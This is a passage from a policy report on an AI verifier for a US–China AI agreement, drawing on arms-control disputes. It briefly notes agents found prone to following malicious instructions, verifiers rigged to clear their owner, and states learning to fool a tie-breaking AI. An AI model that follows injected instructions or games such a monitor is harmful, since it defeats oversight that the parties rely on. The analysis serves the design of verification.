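These arguments are compatible with strict limits on outages, because a malfunctioning verifier can do harm in seconds while a cheat needs weeks. The agreement could make stopping immediate but attach more conditions the longer the verifier stays off:

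1. An officer from either state can cut the verifier's connections at any time, without asking anyone. A second switch cuts the power if information is still escaping.
2. Within 24 hours, the state that stopped the verifier explains why in writing. The sensors and log storage keep running.
3. Within a week, engineers from both states check the hash of the weights and test the verifier on cases with known answers. If it passes but one state refuses to restart it, that refusal counts as a unilateral suspension.
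4. If the verifier is still off on day 14, inspectors begin visiting every site.

Disconnecting a faulty machine before turning off its power preserves its memory, which may show what went wrong. But the memory may also contain secrets from both sides, so the states would have to agree beforehand on who may examine it. They should stop only the faulty machine, because if a fault in China also halted the verifier in the United States, both countries would go unmonitored.

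### Cameras in Iran

Iran has reduced IAEA monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped letting the agency see recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running, and Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Cameras covered by an older agreement remained, so the IAEA could still monitor declared nuclear material. But it could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making.

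The break became much more serious after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran suspended cooperation. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb, and it doesn't know what has happened to that stock since. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

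Each side blames the other. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

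Iran's objection is partly reasonable, since giving inspectors access could show an attacker which equipment had survived. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested that inspectors return gradually. A verifier agreement should provide for war by requiring each state to preserve its logs even if inspectors have to leave.

A long gap in monitoring would be harder to repair in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one. If inspectors return to Iran, they may still be able to find and weigh the uranium. A prohibited training run produces a file that fits on a portable drive, and the chips can then go back to ordinary work. Without the logs, inspectors who later counted the chips would learn almost nothing about how they had been used.

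### North Korea and the last day of notice

From 1994, IAEA inspectors monitored a freeze on plutonium production at North Korea's Yongbyon site, which held about 8,000 spent fuel rods. In December 2002, as its nuclear deal with the United States collapsed, North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. By mid-2003, North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second test the following month.

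The first expulsion gave clear warning more than three years before the bomb. Outside governments negotiated and applied pressure but did not stop the programme. Automatic inspections after an outage would not help against a state willing to close its borders to every inspector, so the other state would also need a plan for responding to a refusal.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 January 2003, ten days after the inspectors left. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea had given notice once before, in March 1993, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only that one day remained. Other members never agreed on whether this was valid. A verifier agreement should state that a state that cancels its notice must start the full notice period again if it later decides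 to leave.

### Notice periods

Scher and colleagues give the notice periods for the chemical weapons and outer space treaties, and the Arms Control Association gives New START's.

| Agreement | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nobody |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, whose exit remains disputed |
| New START | 3 months | Nobody; Russia suspended instead |
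| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, which left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, which left in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 6 months | United States (2020) and Russia (2021) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 6 months | Nobody; it is not in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Nobody |
| Both MIRI proposals | 12 months | Not applicable |

A notice period gives governments time to negotiate and lets the other state prepare. Even under the fast timetable in the previous section, approving a replacement verifier would take four months, which is longer than the notice the NPT requires. Six months' notice would leave some time to build the replacement, and twelve would be safer. A long notice period protects the other state only if monitoring continues until the last day. If the departing state shuts the verifier off on the first day, the agreement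 should let the other state leave immediately.

### What MIRI would ask of a departing state

Both MIRI proposals let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that also appears in many arms treaties. During the 12 months' notice, the departing state would have to help the others confirm that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. It would hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

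Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. They also cite North Korea as evidence that sanctions may not prevent a withdrawal or its consequences. Their plan allows for stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. States could also place important AI equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it after a withdrawal.

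The two proposals differ over who would supervise the handover. In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, the international agency would supervise it. In the later plan, the council's member states and the technical body would oversee it together, and the council would approve who took control of the chips. If China left while the council had only its original two members, China could veto every proposed recipient. The plan would then leave China only the option of disabling the chips, which it would probably refuse to do if it was leaving in order to use them.

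These terms would be too severe for Daley's agreement, which doesn't ban powerful models. A state is unlikely to join such an agreement if leaving means giving up its AI industry. The agreement's exit terms should focus on the verifier, which neither MIRI proposal covers.

### Taking the verifier apart

| Item | What should happen on exit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The owners destroy all copies and key shares in front of witnesses from both states | Somebody has a hidden copy |
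| Stored data | Each state seals its own logs until a final audit ends, then deletes them | Copies of shared sensor data remain in the other country |
| Signing keys | The secretariat cancels them and publishes hashes of all earlier verdicts | Somebody trusts a forgery without checking the list |
| Equipment | Both states watch the destruction of parts that held secrets; other parts return to their owners | Somebody swaps or copies a part before its destruction |
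| Knowledge | Each state keeps what its engineers have learned | A state uses it to evade another verifier |

Without the final audit, a state could leave in order to destroy evidence. The audit should cover every run before the exit date, including those from the notice period. The departing state may object to an audit by a rival it no longer trusts, so the agreement should set the scope and a deadline in advance. The states can keep the hashes afterwards, since these reveal very little and can later prove whether a surviving log is genuine.

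Cancelling a signing key doesn't by itself expose a backdated forged verdict, because the signature would still look valid. The secretariat should therefore publish the hashes of all genuine verdicts when a state leaves, so that anyone can check a disputed verdict against the list.

The hardest problem is that a departing state keeps what it has learned, as a partner leaving the space station, ITER or CERN would. Any remaining members should treat the departure like a theft of the weights and replace both the model and the secret test cases.

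If the agreement has only two members, one departure ends it. With more members, the others could continue if they had enough money and could create new keys without the departing state's shares. But if the United States or China left, the verifier would lose much of its evidence. Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow.

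## Settling conflicting verdicts

A disputed verdict could give a state a reason to suspend or leave an agreement. Suppose the American verifier reports that a Chinese training run broke the rules, and the Chinese verifier clears the same run. The two governments can estimate how likely it is that the run broke the rules before they argue about how to respond.

### What a split verdict is worth

In the reference case, 1 declared run in 100 is a violation, so the odds of a violation start at 1 to 99. A verifier flags 90% of violations and 2% of compliant runs, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 45. It clears 10% of violations and 98% of compliant runs, so a clearance divides the odds by 9.8.

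| Verdicts on one run | Odds of a violation | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second verifier | 45 to 99 | 31% |
| Two independent alarms | 2,025 to 99 | 95% |
| One alarm and one honest, independent clearance | 4.6 to 99 | 4% |
| One alarm, and a clearance from a verifier that would have cleared the run anyway | 45 to 99 | 31% |

If a verifier always clears its owner, its clearance carries no information, so the chance goes back to 31%. If the verifiers' errors had the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, two alarms would put the chance at 46% instead of 95%.

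Washington and Beijing could therefore calculate 31% and 4% from the same two verdicts without either making a mistake, because they disagree about whether the Chinese verifier is honest. Washington would calculate about 20% if it thought that verifier was equally likely to be honest or rigged. If Beijing suspected that the American verifier accuses China on command, the alarm would be worthless and the chance would be about 0.1%.

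Two honest, independent verifiers would disagree on about eight runs a year. Most of these disagreements would have an innocent explanation, but roughly once every three years one would stem from a real violation, so the states could not safely ignore them all.

### From a hash check to the council

The states should try the cheapest explanations first. The time limits here are only suggestions:

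1. On day 1, both states compare the hashes of the input data, the model, its instructions and its thresholds. One verifier may have read an incomplete log or run an old version.
2. On day 2, each state re-runs its verifier while the other's engineers watch. If a verdict changes although the inputs have not, the machine is unreliable and its owner has to repair it.
3. By day 5, the states exchange test cases that resemble the disputed run and have answers both accept, such as old runs that inspectors examined in person. They also remove one piece of evidence at a time from the disputed case to see which piece changes the verdict.
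4. By day 7, engineers from both sides identify the cause of the disagreement, or report that they can't.
5. By day 10, they apply a third method that relies on neither model, such as repeating part of the computation or checking the site's electricity use.
6. By day 14, inspectors visit the site.
7. If the states still disagree, the case goes to the council that governs the agreement.

A missed deadline should move the case to the next step automatically, because a state hiding a 60-day run gains from every delay. Daley points out that catching a forbidden run after its owner has trained and copied the model informs the other states but comes too late to warn them. The states could also pause the disputed run while they investigate, as the space station's partners took precautions over the air leak without agreeing on its cause.

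The fourth step matters most, because each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How engineers could recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The verdicts agree once both verifiers read the same complete logs | Repair the sensor or supply the missing logs |
| Treaty wording | Both verifiers find the same facts, but one counts two linked data centres together and the other counts them separately | The governments agree on an interpretation and apply it to later cases |
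| Threshold | The models are 72% and 68% confident, and the agreed cut-off is 70% | Treat the result as "cannot tell" and collect more evidence |
| Model | The data, rules and thresholds match, but the models are 95% and 10% confident | Go on to the third method, then test both models on similar cases |

When the states exchange test cases, they should release only the totals, as in the joint test of the two verifiers.

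Governments have had little practice at settling such disagreements about AI, so arms control offers better examples. No two national AI institutes seem to have published opposite conclusions about the same model in 2025 or 2026 and then tried to reconcile them. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. There seems to be no official Chinese evaluation using the same tests to compare with this result.

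### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons (kt), equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, as van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised it to 150 kt overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Both countries began observing the treaty in 1976, although the US Senate had not approved it.

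Seismologists estimate the force of an explosion, called its yield, in two steps. They calculate a magnitude from the size of the waves that reach distant stations, then convert it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there and the formula overestimates its yield. The Americans had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. When they set off an 80 kt explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put it at 300 kt.

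*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a formula for the Soviet site: magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kt). Sykes puts the difference between the two sites at about 0.35 magnitude units. Ignoring this difference multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.79), or about 2.8, so a legal 150 kt test would look like one of about 415 kt.

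In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaints. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. A test at the 150 kt limit would therefore still look like one of about 250 kt. The panel had accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a violation. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

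Seismologists outside the government objected. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used waves that travel along the Earth's surface as a check and confirmed a large difference between the sites. Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failing to allow for geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating. Seismologists estimated yields above 150 kt for about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests, and for about as many American tests when they used the same methods. If a country often tests right at a limit, some estimates will exceed it because every measurement contains random error.

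Officials also misdescribed that random error. They said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kt might really have been 300 kt. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300 kt test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing that small. A state that cheated couldn't count on the error to hide it, since a 200 kt test might just as easily look like 250 kt.

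Combining different kinds of wave would have reduced the random error. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, their average is accurate to within K^(1/√Z). For example, averaging three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two gives a result accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share, and the states faced that problem as long as nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured the yield of a Soviet test at the test site.

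### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments agreed to set off one explosion each, in Nevada and in Kazakhstan, with planned yields of 100 to 150 kt. Both teams brought their own equipment to both sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments time how quickly it shortens. Engineers use this to calculate how fast the shock wave spread and how large the explosion was. But if they misjudge the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre, the estimate for a test near the limit is wrong by about 50 kt.

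The governments classified the results, but Sykes cites a *New York Times* report that American instruments measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kt and Soviet ones at 122 kt. These figures fitted the yields seismologists had calculated after fully correcting for geology. The American explosion caused some embarrassment because CORRTEX, the method Washington favoured, put it at 155 to 163 kt, above the treaty's limit, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers gave 140 kt, and the State Department announced that the test had complied.

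In the experiment, each country's experts measured one explosion at the other's site, giving them the data they needed to correct the formula. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. In February 1990 the US government stopped referring to "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and ratification followed on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

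The instruments were only partly responsible for this. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty for years, and that several technical reviews had already found no basis for the accusations. Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a test ban, but the record supports him on the reviews. By 1988 both governments wanted agreements, and the experiment gave Washington a respectable way to back down. Better measurements also didn't prove perfect compliance. Sykes found five Soviet tests with estimates between 157 and 170 kt, all consistent with the limit, but said the method still couldn't confirm a breach of 10% or less.

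Engineers working on AI verification have taken the experiment as a model. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo names it as an inspiration and describes a trial system that uses network taps to check work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing similar equipment against a government-funded team that tries to defeat it and publishes both its failures and its successes. Two rivals could go further by each running a training job of an agreed size and letting both sides measure the two jobs with their own instruments. If one verifier consistently overestimated the size of Chinese runs because Chinese chips produce different logs, the known jobs would reveal the error before it led to an accusation.

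### The missile that Washington would not go to see

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), American intelligence had concluded that Russia first ran a set of tests in which the missile flew well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. In a second set, Russia flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher on land. Together, the tests let Russia develop a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck.

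Russia at first complained that the Americans had supplied too little evidence. After Washington named the missile in 2017, Russia admitted the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty. The general in charge of Russian artillery gave its maximum range as 480 km, 20 km below the limit (South China Morning Post's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019)). Russia made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

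The treaty had a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, and either side could call a meeting. The commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*) and again in December 2017, but it resolved nothing. *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty. OK, show it*, from the Brookings Institution, suggested that the commission work out how Russia could show the missile to American experts.

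Russia offered something similar in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia would display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania were harmless. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Eight days later, Russia showed journalists and foreign military officers a launcher and a missile canister, but not the missile (The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty Busting Missile* (2019)). No American or NATO official attended. The commission did not meet that year, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

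This dispute differs from the one over Soviet tests partly for technical reasons. An explosion releases a definite amount of energy, and stations in many countries record it. A missile's maximum range is a capability, which a demonstration may not reveal. Russia could have flown the 9M729 with less fuel, and inspecting the canister would have shown even less about its range. The best evidence was the earlier long flight, but the United States had observed it through intelligence and didn't want to reveal everything it knew.

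Politics probably mattered more. The Soviet Union would lose nothing if an experiment cleared it, and the United States could accept that result because its own testing would continue. In 2019 an honest demonstration might have forced Russia to give up missiles it had already deployed. The United States also had a reason to leave the INF Treaty, since withdrawal freed it to develop missiles of the same range. Neither side seemed to be working towards a negotiated solution in early February, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*.

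Measurement is therefore most likely to settle a dispute when both states can accept either result. The states can help by writing the AI agreement around questions more like the one in the first dispute. For example, whether a run used more computation than its owner declared has a numerical answer that engineers can check against known jobs. Asking whether a cluster could train a forbidden model leads to an argument about capability, which is where the 9M729 dispute stalled.

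### Split samples and a poisoning in Salisbury

Chemical weapons inspectors divide their samples to avoid depending on one laboratory. The OPCW sends portions to at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, and the inspected state may keep a portion for its own analysis. The OPCW also mixes in control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which they are, so a laboratory that reports poison in a clean sample loses credibility.

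In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a military nerve agent, blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification. Russia proposed a joint investigation instead, but the OPCW's council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Four laboratories tested samples for the OPCW, which confirmed Britain's identification in April. Its published summary did not say who had made or used the poison.

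Russia rejected the findings. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had also found BZ, a different chemical that incapacitates people temporarily. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ came from a control sample its staff had prepared. The control sample was meant to make the results more credible, but it gave the accused state a way to cast doubt on them.

The split samples convinced many governments of the poison's identity, but they did not make Russia accept the result or establish who was responsible. Rival states could use the same method for computer logs, with the advantage that every laboratory can receive an identical copy. The laboratories would have to work in sealed rooms because the logs are secret. To guard against a repeat of the BZ argument, the secretariat could give both states a hash of the list of control cases before the tests begin.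 If a control case later appeared in an accusation, the secretariat could reveal the list to prove that the case was a control.

### A third AI or a human panel

When two verifiers disagree, a third could break the tie. In the worst case, each state's verifier always clears its owner. The verifiers would still raise about six alarms a year against the rival's runs, about four of them false. A third AI with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm about 1.7 of these alarms a year, and 95% of those would be real violations. It would dismiss the other four or so, including a real violation about once every five or six years.

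Those results depend heavily on independence. With a correlation of 0.5, the third AI would confirm nearly four alarms a year, and only 46% would be correct. Its origin could also be a problem. If its developers started from an American model, Beijing would see two American verifiers outvoting a Chinese one. Either state could reject the outcome for the same reasons it rejected the first verdict.

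Unlike an AI limited to three verdicts, human experts can question the engineers who ran the job, ask for a missing document and explain their conclusion to a sceptical legislature. But they remember what they read, so the inspected state will want to keep them away from its best secrets. They are also slow, and their governments can put pressure on them. A panel of two Americans, two Chinese and a neutral chair might split two against two every time, leaving the chair alone to decide whether a great power had broken an arms agreement.

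Humans should make the final decision, because the remaining question is often what the treaty means or whom to believe. The third AI can decide how soon the panel reviews a case. If it confirmed an alarm, the panel would take the case at once, which would happen less than twice a year on the independent figures. The panel would also examine a random selection of the alarms it dismissed, so that a state that had learned to fool the third AI could not be sure of avoiding review. Daley notes that even a perfect cryptographic protocol cannot determine who should judge ambiguous evidence.

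### How many inspections are enough

Inspecting the site is the most direct way to settle a dispute, and treaties make it easier or harder through their voting rules. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the 51 executive council members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members could block it by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

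Neither rule would work for a council of two. Under the first, the accused state could block every inspection, and under the second it couldn't block any. The United States and China could instead allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote. They would have to agree on the number, as Washington and Moscow tried to do in 1963.

Those two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev regarded inspections as an opening for spies. In December 1962 he nevertheless offered two or three a year, because conversations with American representatives had led him to believe this would be enough. Kennedy replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that his negotiator had mentioned eight to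 ten. The Americans, who had once asked for twenty, came down to seven, but the Soviets stayed at three.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a bomb. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 10% chance of finding it with seven visits and about a 4% chance with three. Scientists could calculate those chances, but a government had to decide whether a 4% risk of exposure would deter its rival and how much spying it would tolerate to raise that risk.

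Daley adds that disagreements about inspection procedures and treaty language were obstacles too, along with the gap between three and seven inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* attributes Kennedy's acceptance of a treaty that did not ban underground tests to Khrushchev's resistance to inspections, though Moscow could equally have blamed Washington for refusing three.

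If the verifiers in the reference case honestly disagreed on eight runs a year, the same three inspections would cover 37% of the disputed runs and the same seven would cover 86%. But each inspection would also let foreign inspectors see inside another data centre. The two governments should agree on the number of inspections before the verifier's first case, while neither knows which of them will be accused next.
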